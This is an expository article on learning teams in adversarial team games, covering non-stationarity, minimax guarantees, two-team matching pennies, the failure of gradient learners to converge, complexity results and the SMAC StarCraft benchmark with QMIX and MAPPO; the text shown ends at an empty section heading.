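# Learning teams against adapting opponents: why no fixed strategy wins consistently in adversarial team games

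## Team games, learning opponents and what a fixed strategy can guarantee

An adversarial team game is a game between two sides, at least one of them a team, in which teammates share one payoff and whatever one side gains the other loses. In bridge, for example, two partners hold different cards, may not show them to each other, and win or lose together. Squad battles in video games and robot volleyball are also adversarial team games. Over the past decade researchers have trained teams of software agents to play such games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In much of this work the learning team faced an opponent that followed the same script in every match.

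Team games are harder to learn when the opponents learn too. In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set learning teams against each other in the strategy game StarCraft II. The win rates fluctuated, and the researchers concluded that "no fixed strategy can guarantee a consistent victory". A fixed strategy is a policy, or a random mixture of policies, that no longer changes, whatever the opponent does. The conclusion has at least three possible meanings, each resting on different evidence. Distinguishing them requires some terms from machine learning and game theory.

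### How a team learns

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally define an adversarial team game in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*. The players split into two teams, every member of a team receives the same payoff, and the two teams' total payoffs sum to zero. A team may have a single member, so the definition also covers two poker players colluding against a third.

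*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) separates an agent's policy from its learning algorithm. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the agent's observations into actions or probabilities of actions. The learning algorithm is the procedure that updates the policy from experience. A report that one method beat another may concern either the policy or the algorithm, and a result about one may not hold for the other, because a good algorithm may well have produced a poor policy halfway through training.

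The usual model of a learning team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which Amato (2024) sets out in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. At each time step, all agents act at once, each from its own limited view. Their joint action moves the world to a new state, each agent receives a new local observation, and the team receives one reward. Because no agent sees the whole state, agents usually do better by acting on their history of observations than on the latest one alone. For example, a soldier that saw an enemy walk behind a hill two seconds ago should take into account that the enemy may still be there.

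Separate views and a shared reward make learning hard. If each of $N$ agents has ten actions, the team has $10^N$ joint actions to explore. The shared reward also does not identify which agent earned it. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents gathering resources on a grid. One walks away from a resource it can see just as its partner collects another. The team's reward goes up, so the learning algorithm reinforces the mistake.

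Most researchers respond by training the agents with full information and then having each one act on its own observations alone. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use the true state of the world, the teammates' policies or any other available information. Amato sorts most of these methods into two families. Value factorisation estimates how good a joint action is for the team by combining separate estimates, one per agent, so that each agent can later choose its actions using only its own estimate. Centralised-critic methods give each agent its own policy and use a single evaluator with access to all the information to assess those policies during training.

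Amato notes that a decentralised problem of this kind always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, meaning it never randomises. A scripted opponent is part of the environment in such a problem, so a team can be completely predictable against it and still play optimally.

### Why a learning opponent breaks the model

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of next states and rewards. Old experience remains a reliable guide to new decisions only if this assumption holds.

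Leave partial views aside for a moment and write $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ for the probability that state $s$ turns into $s'$ when the learning team plays $a$ and the opponent plays $b$. Let $\pi(b \mid s)$ be the opponent's policy. What the learning team actually experiences is an average over the opponent's choices:

$$T_\pi(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The rules of the game, $T$, never change, but whenever the opponent updates its policy $\pi$, the dynamics the agent experiences, $T_\pi$, change too, and the best action may change with them. This is called non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. If the opponent does not learn, $T_\pi$ stays fixed even when the opponent plays at random, and single-agent methods then suffice, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017). By the same reasoning, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent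 Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, because the other agents have updated theirs. A falling win rate therefore does not by itself show that a policy has got worse.

The standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning assume a stationary environment, so they don't apply when other agents are also learning. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that agents may enter an endless cycle of adapting to one another. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), learners that ignore the others' learning may fail to converge in theory but still perform acceptably in practice.

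### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show exactly what an adapting opponent can and cannot do. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The other player receives the negative of each entry, which makes the game zero-sum. A best response is a strategy that does best against a given strategy. If one player always plays rock, the opponent's best response is to always play paper, which wins every round. An opponent can also exploit a player who randomises badly. Against a player who chooses scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, an opponent who always plays rock wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, an average gain of 0.4 per round.

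In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move a third of the time wins, loses and ties equally often against any opponent. No opponent can reduce this strategy's average payoff below zero, but it also earns only zero against a player who always chooses rock.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured how strategies fare in 1,000-round matches against 43 programs written for tournaments in the early 2000s. Always playing rock lost 610 points per match on average and lost all 1,000 rounds to its worst opponent. Playing each move with equal probability averaged zero. The best program, Greenberg, averaged +288, and none of the 43 beat it by more than about four points on average. Greenberg is itself a fixed strategy, since its code does not change from match to match, but it predicts the opponent's moves from the history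 of the match, which is a large part of why it scores well.

The standard measure of a strategy's weakness is its exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it beyond the value of the game. The value is the payoff when both sides play as well as possible. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, so always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 per round, the scissors-heavy mixture 0.4, and the even mixture 0.

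In larger games nobody can search every possible opponent, so measured exploitability is usually only a lower bound. For each of the 43 programs, Lanctot and colleagues first looked for the most damaging opponent among the other programs, and these opponents gained 316 points per match on average. When they trained new learners against each program separately, the average rose to 420. A policy that no opponent in a test set can exploit may still be exploitable by one outside it.

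The same experiments show a tension between being hard to beat and exploiting weak opponents. An algorithm designed to approach the unexploitable mixture ended up close to it, so it was hard to beat but won almost nothing from weak opponents. A learner trained directly against the 43 programs earned about 220 per match, but when the researchers trained it on 33 and tested it on the other ten, it earned only 120 to 130.

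### The minimax theorem and Nash equilibrium

Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, introduces the central theorem by asking whether it is better to move first or second. Moving second cannot hurt, because the second player can always do what she would have done anyway. If the first player must announce a single move it plainly helps: announce rock and you meet paper. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the advantage vanishes once the first player may announce a mixture instead, with the dice still to roll. For a payoff matrix $A$ and mixtures $x$ and $y$,

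$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top A y .$$

The number on both sides is the value of the game.

Roughgarden's proof uses linear programming. Once the second player knows the mixture $x$, she has no need to randomise, since some single move does best against it. The first player's task is then to make the worst column of the table as good as possible. That is a linear programme, and the task of the other player, when she has to go first, is its dual, so the two have the same optimum. For rock-paper-scissors the calculation fits in a few lines. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and let $v$ be the payoff that the mixture guarantees. The three possible replies, in the order rock, paper, scissors, give

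$$v \le p - s, \qquad v \le s - r, \qquad v \le r - p .$$

Adding them gives $3v \le 0$, so no mixture guarantees more than zero. A mixture guarantees exactly zero only if all three differences are zero, which means $r = p = s = 1/3$.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that solve the minimax problem, and all of them give the same payoffs. A player can therefore compute an equilibrium strategy in private and use it against anyone.

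How much such a strategy wins depends on the opponent. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that the equilibrium cannot win on average in rock-paper-scissors, whereas in a more complex game an opponent who makes mistakes will lose to it. Their poker program Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents' observed tendencies, and it beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The two-player guarantee does not cover six players, so this result is empirical, but it shows that a strategy that ignores its opponents' habits can win consistently against people who make mistakes. Brown and Sandholm explain that they avoided exploiting opponents' weaknesses because a program that shifts its strategy to do so generally becomes exploitable itself, since the opponent may shift too.

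A game between two teams is not automatically a two-player game, because teammates may fail to coordinate. Suppose two teammates each choose A or B, and the team earns 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, since either would lose by switching alone, even though both would gain by switching together. Carminati and colleagues treat each team as one player, a coordinator who picks a plan for all members before the game starts. The minimax theorem then applies, provided that teammates have shared randomness, a random signal that the opponents cannot see. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), a team with enough communication to coordinate all its actions can secure the full value of the two-player game. If teammates must randomise separately, the theorem no longer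 applies and the order of moves may matter.

### Why no strategy can promise more than an even result

In a symmetric game both sides have the same options and the same prospects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, express this for the zero-sum case as $u(a,b) = -u(b,a)$, where $u(a,b)$ is the payoff to strategy $a$ against strategy $b$. Put the same strategy on both sides and the equation becomes $u(a,a) = -u(a,a)$, so $u(a,a) = 0$. A guarantee has to hold against every opponent, and one possible opponent is a copy. Hence, for every strategy $a$,

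$$\min_b u(a,b) \;\le\; u(a,a) \;=\; 0 .$$

This argument applies to random mixtures, neural networks and whole teams, because the opponent can copy any of them. No strategy can therefore guarantee a win rate above 50%, counting a draw as half a win. Showing that some strategy reaches this limit requires the minimax theorem, and a team without shared randomness may fall short of it.

The ceiling depends on the game being symmetric. The copy argument does not apply to one of Li and colleagues' battles, five marines against six, because the larger squad may have a strategy that beats everything the smaller one can try. The ceiling also does not limit what a strategy earns against the opponents it meets. Greenberg's expected score against itself is zero, but it still wins 288 points a match against the field.

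### Cycles and self-play

Zhang and colleagues call a game transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A game is non-transitive when that rule fails. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) classes rock-paper-scissors, the extreme case, as fully cyclic, with the even mixture as its only equilibrium. Where cycles exist, a ranking of strategies depends on which strategies are included. Greenberg earned the most of the 43 programs, but there were only five rivals that it outperformed against every opponent.

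Cycles matter for training because of self-play, in which a policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself. The basic version uses only the latest copy. If the first policy always plays rock, the best response is paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new policy beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, so a chart of wins against the previous version would show constant success even though training was only repeating the same three strategies. Zhang and colleagues describe basic self-play as effective in transitive games but prone to cyclic learning in non-transitive ones.

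Keeping the old policies helps. Recent forms of fictitious self-play draw each training opponent at random from all earlier versions. The double-oracle method computes the equilibrium among the policies stored so far and adds a best response to that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts with rock, it adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then the even mixture, and the search ends because no reply gains anything against it. A football match or a squad battle has too many possible policies to list, so experiments are needed to show how well a stored collection represents them.

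### Three claims in one sentence

One meaning of "no fixed strategy wins consistently" is that an opponent can counter predictable play. This claim is about particular policies, and the direct test is to freeze one and train an opponent to beat it. The claim does not hold in every game. In games like Go, where both players see the whole board and take turns, a perfect player could reveal its whole strategy in advance without doing any worse. A Go program that loses to a trained opponent has therefore made mistakes, and predictability only makes them easier to find.

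An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game, and no strategy can guarantee more. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the best possible guarantee is therefore an even result. Experiments cannot overturn this mathematical result, but they can show how far a trained policy falls short of the value, a gap called exploitability.

Li and colleagues separately report, from their StarCraft battles, that no learning algorithm is best in every scenario. This claim generalises from the algorithms and scenarios they tried, so a better algorithm could refute it. That would not affect the claim about guarantees, because even an algorithm that found an equilibrium in every game would produce strategies that can guarantee only an even result in symmetric games.

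The fluctuating win rates behind the original sentence came from two teams that both kept learning, so they are mainly evidence of non-stationarity and only indirect evidence for any of the three claims. The next nine cases, which range from a coin game for two pairs of players to programs that play Go, should also be judged by how directly they test each claim. Testing the predictability claim requires freezing a policy and training an opponent against it. Testing the guarantee claim requires a comparison with the value of the game, and testing the algorithm claim requires comparing learning procedures across scenarios rather than comparing a few trained policies.

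## Two-against-two matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a point if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. The value of the game is zero, and at the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2023) puts two players on each side and calls the result generalised matching pennies. The team version has only four players with two moves each, so we can work out by hand what a fixed strategy can guarantee and what happens when all four players learn.

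All four choose at the same moment without talking. A team agrees if its two members choose the same side. When both teams agree, they play ordinary matching pennies, and Team A wins if the sides match. When only one team agrees, it collects an amount $w$ from the other, where $w$ lies between 0 and 1. When neither agrees, nobody pays. Team A's payoffs are:

| Team A's choices | Team B: both heads | Team B: one of each | Team B: both tails |
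|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1 | $w$ | −1 |
| One of each | $-w$ | 0 | $-w$ |
| Both tails | −1 | $w$ | 1 |

Team B receives the negative of each entry. The numerical examples use $w = 0.5$ unless they state another value.

### What separate coins guarantee

Suppose each member of Team A flips a fair coin of their own and plays whatever it shows. The team then plays two heads a quarter of the time, two tails a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. If both members of Team B always choose heads, Team A's average payoff is

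$$\tfrac14 (1) + \tfrac12 (-w) + \tfrac14 (-1) = -\tfrac{w}{2}.$$

The wins and losses at matching pennies cancel, leaving the penalty for disagreeing. With $w = 0.5$, Team A loses 0.25 per game on average to an opponent that never randomises.

Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that the game's only Nash equilibrium is for each of the four players to flip a separate fair coin. If one member of Team B switches to always choosing heads while the partner keeps flipping, the two still agree only half the time, and Team B's average payoff stays at zero. Team B gains only if both members switch together. The equilibrium therefore does not give Team A the guarantee it would give a single player, because Team B's members can change strategy together.

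Could Team A do better with some other pair of separate coins? Write each player's probability of heads as one half plus a lean, with leans $p_1, p_2$ for Team A and $q_1, q_2$ for Team B. The table then reduces to one line, which gives Team A's average payoff:

$$u = (p_1+p_2)(q_1+q_2) + 2w\,(p_1p_2 - q_1q_2).$$

The first product is the matching-pennies contest between the two teams' overall leans. The rest is the reward for agreeing, which a team earns when its members lean the same way. If Team A commits to its leans and Team B then chooses its best reply, Team A gets

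$$-\,|p_1+p_2| \;-\; \frac{w}{2} \;+\; 2w\,p_1p_2 .$$

When both members of Team A lean towards heads, they agree more often, but they lose more from Team B guessing their side than they gain from agreeing. Their best choice is not to lean at all, which guarantees $-w/2$. The same calculation applies to Team B, so if Team B commits first, Team A can get $w/2$. The difference between the two orders of commitment, called the duality gap, is $w$, or 0.5 in the example. By the minimax theorem, the gap is zero in two-player zero-sum games, but Leonard Schulman and Umesh Vazirani showed in 2019 that it is generally positive in games between two teams.

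### What a hidden shared coin adds

Suppose the two members of Team A can see a fair coin that Team B cannot. Both play the side it lands on, so they always match, but Team B cannot tell which side they will play. If Team B's players also match each other, Team A wins half the games and loses half. If Team B's players choose different sides, Team A receives a payoff of $w$ every time. The table compares three fixed plans at $w = 0.5$.

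| Team A's plan | Against both heads | Against one of each | Against both tails | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always heads | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Two separate fair coins | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| One shared hidden coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Zero is also the most that any plan can guarantee Team A, because Team B can hold it to zero by using a hidden coin of its own. The copy argument for symmetric games does not establish this, since one team wants to match and the other does not, but each team can still guarantee itself zero. Team A's coin has to stay hidden because if Team B could see it, Team B would pick the opposite side and win a full point every game, leaving Team A worse off than with two separate coins.

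Game theorists have names for these two kinds of guarantee. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium in 1997 for a team that faces a single adversary. The members may agree in advance on how each of them will randomise, but each then draws alone. The team's value is

$$v_{\text{separate}} = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\ \min_{y}\ u(x_1,\dots,x_k,y),$$

where $x_i$ is member $i$'s own mixture and $y$ is the adversary's. This is also the Nash equilibrium that pays the team most. If the team has a correlation device, such as the hidden coin, it may choose one distribution over joint plans in place of separate mixtures, and the maximum becomes the value of an ordinary two-player game. With a single adversary choosing both of Team B's sides, the two values in matching pennies are −0.25 and 0.

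To measure how much a team loses in general when it cannot correlate, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, rescale all payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and divide the team's value with correlation by its value without. In matching pennies, the rescaled values are 0.5 and 0.375, a ratio of 1.33. Their worst case is a game in which the team earns 1 if every member picks the same action as the adversary and 0 otherwise. With $m$ actions each and $n$ players including the adversary, a correlated team earns $1/m$ and a team whose members randomise separately earns $1/m^{n-1}$, so the ratio is $m^{n-2}$. Four teammates with ten actions each would earn 0.1 with a shared signal and 0.0001 without one.

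In the same game with two teammates and two actions each, correlated play earns the team 0.5 and the team-maxmin equilibrium earns 0.25. A poorly chosen Nash equilibrium can earn nothing, as when both teammates choose heads and the adversary chooses tails. Neither teammate can improve on that result by switching alone.

Typical losses look much smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated random payoff tables for three to five players, 100 for each size, and the average ratio stayed close to 1. In three-player games it levelled off at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. These figures slightly overstate the loss, because the researchers divided by the best separate strategy their solver found, which may fall short of the true optimum. In models of price competition between firms (Bertrand oligopoly), however, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew. Random tables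 don't specially reward teammates for choosing the same action, so 1.15 is probably a poor guide to games built around such rewards.

In games that unfold over time, a team's chances can depend on whether teammates can talk during play or only beforehand. In an example from Celli and Gatti (2018), *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, the adversary picks one of $m$ moves. A spy on the team sees the move but cannot act, and the other teammates must match it. If the spy can report, the team always wins. If the team can only agree on plans in advance, it wins $1/m$ of the time. In random sequential games, however, Celli and Gatti measured an extremely small loss from having no communication during play. Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games*, study teams that can coordinate only before play,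 as bridge partners, colluding poker players or drones might.

Joint planning can also require a lot of computation. In matching pennies the team has four joint plans, and a small linear programme finds the best mixture of them, but a team of ten players with two actions each has 1,024. In sequential games each plan must cover every situation a member might meet. Carminati and colleagues replace the team with a coordinator that sees only what all members know and issues an instruction for each possible private hand. Standard two-player methods then apply, but the converted game may be exponentially larger than the original, and finding the team's optimal strategy is NP-hard.

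A shared signal is useful only if teammates follow it. In matching pennies they have reason to, because a player who sees heads knows that the partner sees heads too, and deviating would only make the team disagree. Teammates with different payoffs may not follow the signal. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, uses the game of chicken as an example. If both players give way, they earn 6 each. If only one dares, that player earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both dare, they earn nothing. When each player's payoff is replaced with the team average, the best plan is for both to give way. With the real payoffs, each player then prefers to dare, and if both do, the team gets nothing. A signal can instead recommend that both give way with probability 1/2, and that only the first player or only the second dares with probability 1/4 each.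 Neither player then gains by disobeying, and the team earns 10.5 in total on average.

### Why gradient learners spiral away

If separate fair coins are the only equilibrium, one might at least hope that four learning players would find it. The simplest rule is gradient descent-ascent, in which each player nudges its own probability in whichever direction currently raises its team's payoff. In terms of leans, with a step size $\eta$, the updates for one member of each team are

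$$\Delta p_1 = \eta\,[(q_1+q_2) + 2w\,p_2], \qquad \Delta q_1 = \eta\,[-(p_1+p_2) + 2w\,q_2],$$

and the partners' updates have the same form. The part in round brackets is the matching-pennies chase: Team A leans towards wherever Team B leans, and Team B leans away from Team A. The part with $w$ is the pull towards agreement, since a player whose partner leans towards heads does better by leaning towards heads too.

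It helps to track the teams' total leans, $P = p_1+p_2$ and $Q = q_1+q_2$, separately from the difference between teammates, $D = p_1 - p_2$:

$$\Delta P = 2\eta\,(wP + Q), \qquad \Delta Q = 2\eta\,(wQ - P), \qquad \Delta D = -2\eta w D .$$

The difference $D$ between teammates shrinks, so they come to play alike. The teams' total leans, $P$ and $Q$, circle around zero because of the chase between the teams, and the pull towards agreement within each team makes the circle grow. With $w = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, $D$ falls by 10% per step while the distance of $(P, Q)$ from zero rises by about 12%. After 35 steps the leans have gone round once and grown about fiftyfold. If both members of Team A start at 51% heads and Team B starts at exactly 50%, this growth carries the players to the edge, where teammates always choose the same side.

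The incentive for teammates to agree also makes flipping separate coins exploitable. Near the equilibrium, once one member of Team B leans slightly towards heads, the partner gains by doing the same. If both continue, they end up always playing heads, which wins 0.25 per game from Team A. So training drifts away from the equilibrium along the same path that an adapting opponent would take to beat it.

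Kalogiannis and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for two-team zero-sum games. Suppose every action has positive probability at the equilibrium, and forcing one player to a single action would give some teammate a strict preference among its own actions. Then gradient descent-ascent with a small enough step reaches the equilibrium from almost no starting point. The proof relies on each player's payoff being linear in its own probabilities, which makes the inward and outward pushes around an equilibrium sum to zero. In matching pennies, the inward push on the two teams' internal differences, $-2w$ each, balances the outward push on the total leans. In games without payoff ties, mixed equilibria generally satisfy the theorem's condition.

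Plain gradient descent-ascent also spirals outward in ordinary matching pennies, so its failure here is not surprising. Researchers designed optimistic gradient descent-ascent and the extra-gradient method to address this problem. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent uses the change in the gradient since the last step to anticipate the opponent's next step. The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to move from the original point. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), both methods converge in two-player zero-sum games.

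These methods can fail in team games. Without the agreement reward ($w = 0$), an extra-gradient step with $\eta = 0.1$ shrinks the total leans by about 2%. At $w = 0.5$, the same step increases them by nearly 10%. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that, from almost every start, gradient descent-ascent, its optimistic version, extra-gradient, and optimistic multiplicative weights (which rescales probabilities by an exponential factor) all fail to settle at any point. The exceptions include starts in which teammates' leans cancel exactly, such as 60% and 40% heads in both teams, but a random start has zero probability of being an exception.

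The theorem holds for $w$ strictly between 0 and 1 and for step sizes below $1/4$ for gradient descent-ascent, below the smaller of $w$ and $1/8$ for the optimistic version, below $w/2$ for extra-gradient, and below the smaller of $1/4$ and $w/2$ for multiplicative weights. These limits matter when the agreement reward is weak. At $w = 0.1$, the extra-gradient limit is 0.05. With a step of 0.2, the leans shrink by about 2% a step under the same equations, so extra-gradient spirals inward. In another two-team example from the same work, however, optimistic gradient descent-ascent and extra-gradient both found the solution. That example was a toy generative model that has to reproduce two clusters of points.

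### Averages and a repair

In two-player zero-sum games, a standard remedy for learners that never settle is to use the average of their strategies over time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past behaviour. In ordinary matching pennies, the current strategy is always pure heads or pure tails, so its exploitability is 1, the maximum, while the exploitability of the average strategy goes to zero.

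For teams, the average may settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis and colleagues doubled the stakes when Team A agrees on heads and Team B also agrees. In their simulations, the averages of all four methods settled at such points.

The result of averaging also depends on whether the members average their behaviour separately or jointly. If Team A alternates in training between both heads and both tails, separate averaging produces two independent fair coins, which guarantee −0.25. Joint averaging produces both heads half the time and both tails half the time, which guarantees 0. To play the joint average, the members must pick the same stored version of the team in each game, which requires shared randomness, as in Team-PSRO, a method that trains whole teams against a population.

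Kalogiannis and colleagues also offer a repair that makes the players settle, borrowed from the engineering of control systems. Each player keeps a second number $\theta$, a slowly updated estimate of the resting point, and adds a correction to every gradient step. Writing $z$ for a player's current probability and $g$ for the gradient of its team's payoff, the updates are

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, g + \eta k\,(z - \theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, p\,(z - \theta).$$

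A negative $k$ pulls the player back towards the estimate, while the estimate drifts towards the player. The pull must exceed the outward push of $2w$, but if it is too strong, the estimate becomes unstable. In matching pennies, $k$ must lie between $-(2w + 2/w)$ and $-2w$. At $w = 0.5$, this range is between −5 and −1, and the researchers used $k = -1.1$ with $p = 0.3$.

The repair's convergence proof is local, so it only covers players who start near an equilibrium. Choosing $k$ requires some knowledge of how the payoffs behave around an equilibrium before that equilibrium has been found. For games in which no single $k$ works, the proof shows that suitable settings exist, but computing them may also require knowing the equilibrium in advance. In matching pennies, the method converges to each player flipping a separate fair coin, so a team that uses it successfully still loses 0.25 per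 game to opponents who agree on heads.

### How hard the equilibrium is to compute

Probably no algorithm can efficiently find Nash equilibria in all games of this kind. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proved that computing an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players on each side. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game with arbitrary payoffs is among the hardest problems in PPAD, so in this respect a contest between two pairs is as hard as a game with no zero-sum structure. The earlier work by Kalogiannis and colleagues had established a weaker form of hardness.

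In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy, which is why linear programming solves these games. The difficulty with teams comes from products of teammates' strategies, like $p_1p_2$, in the payoff formula. Anagnostides and colleagues use such products to build games whose equilibria encode the solutions of logic circuits.

Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that this hardness explains why natural learning methods fail to converge in two-against-two games. It convincingly explains why no efficient method is likely to work in every game. It is less useful for explaining the failure in matching pennies, which is simple enough to solve by hand and where the outward spiral is a sufficient explanation. The hardness also applies to equilibria between players who randomise separately. If both teams have shared randomness, a linear programme over the full table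 of joint plans finds the value, although that table grows exponentially with team size.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) studied self-play, in which both sides follow the same learning algorithm, in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*. They showed that no such process can reach an equilibrium in polynomial time in every symmetric zero-sum game between teams of three, unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, and a particular game may be much easier.

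### One adversary instead of two

Equilibria are easier to approximate when a team faces a single opponent. Computing them to very high precision is still hard. The 2025 work shows that, even for two players against one, this problem is complete for CLS, a class inside PPAD that includes problems such as finding the points where gradient descent stops. For moderate precision, however, there are algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially as the allowed error shrinks. The 2026 result rules out such algorithms for two against two, unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

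Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, proved this for games that move through a series of states, which are much closer to the problems reinforcement learning deals with. In an adversarial team Markov game, a team with one shared reward faces one adversary, and everyone's actions together determine the next state. In each round of their algorithm, every team member takes one gradient step on its own policy, and the adversary then plays a best response to the whole team. After enough rounds, a linear programme computes the adversary's side of the equilibrium. The amount of computation depends on the sum of the players' action counts, not their product. For ten teammates with ten actions each, the sum is 100 and the product is ten billion.

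If the adversary responds fully before the team moves again, the team learns to improve a fixed quantity, its payoff against the worst possible reply, instead of adapting to a changing opponent. Suppose one adversary controls both of Team B's choices in matching pennies. When both members of Team A play heads 60% of the time, their extra agreement raises their payoff by 0.01, but the adversary's reply lowers it by 0.20, so their worst-case payoff falls from −0.25 to −0.44. Under simultaneous learning, the teammates immediately gain from agreeing, while their losses build gradually as the opponents adjust, and by then the teammates favor heads even more.

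The 2022 algorithm needs to know the game's rules, including the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removed that requirement. Each player sees only the state and its own reward, and the number of games needed to reach an approximate equilibrium still grows polynomially. The players must take turns updating their policies, which is a small amount of coordination but more than most self-play training involves.

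Both proofs cover policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state, and opponents that make their decisions as one player. A team of neural networks training against another such team meets neither condition. These methods also find an equilibrium in which teammates randomise separately. In matching pennies against a single adversary, this gives the team 0.25 less per game than it could guarantee if teammates shared a coin flip that the adversary couldn't see.

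## StarCraft squads trained against one scripted opponent

The convergence proofs for team games do not cover teams of neural networks, so the evidence in larger games comes from experiments. The most popular testbed for team learning is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). It is a set of small battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight. The enemy squad in SMAC does not learn, so SMAC experiments cannot show how an adapting opponent affects a team, but they do show how much a team comes to depend on the one opponent it trained against.

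### The battles

SMAC includes StarCraft's combat but not its economy. Each unit on the learning side is a separate agent that can see only within nine map units and attack only within six. It cannot send messages to its teammates. At each step it can move in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy in range, or stop.

The original list has 14 scenarios. In some, the two squads are identical. In others, the enemy has more units, as when ten marines face eleven. A few require a particular tactic. In one, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which fight at close range and are stronger there. The stalkers can win only by kiting, which means shooting, backing away while the zealots give chase, and shooting again. In another, six zealots must block a narrow passage so that 24 zerglings, which are small and fast, cannot surround them.

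A battle ends when one squad is dead or time runs out, and a time-out counts as a defeat for the learning team. During training the team earns reward for damage, for each kill and, most of all, for winning. Researchers report the win rate over 32 test battles, usually averaged over several training runs. Samvelyan and colleagues asked researchers not to change the maps or the enemy's difficulty. Keeping these fixed made results comparable, but it also meant that everyone trained against the same enemy.

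### QMIX and MAPPO

Two algorithms appear in almost every SMAC experiment. QMIX belongs to the value-factorisation family. Each agent has a network that estimates a value $Q_i$ for each of its own actions, given what it has seen so far. During training, a mixing network with access to the full state combines these into one value for the team, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Training moves $Q_{\text{tot}}$ towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next joint action:

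$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{tot}}(s', a').$$

The mixing network must satisfy $\partial Q_{\text{tot}} / \partial Q_i \ge 0$, so a higher value for one agent never lowers the value for the team. In battle, each agent can then pick its own highest-valued action, and together these picks maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The constraint also prevents QMIX from representing some patterns of payoffs. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) shows QMIX failing in a game with two agents and three actions each, where the best outcomes require the agents to match.

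MAPPO uses a centralised critic. The agents usually share one policy network, which turns a local observation into action probabilities. The critic, which sees the whole battle, estimates how well things should go from the current state. If an action turns out better than that estimate, its advantage $A$ is positive and MAPPO makes it more likely. Let $\rho$ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. MAPPO maximises the average of

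$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Raising a good action's probability beyond that range earns nothing more, which keeps each update small. A bonus for randomness keeps the agents exploring.

### One order for the whole enemy squad

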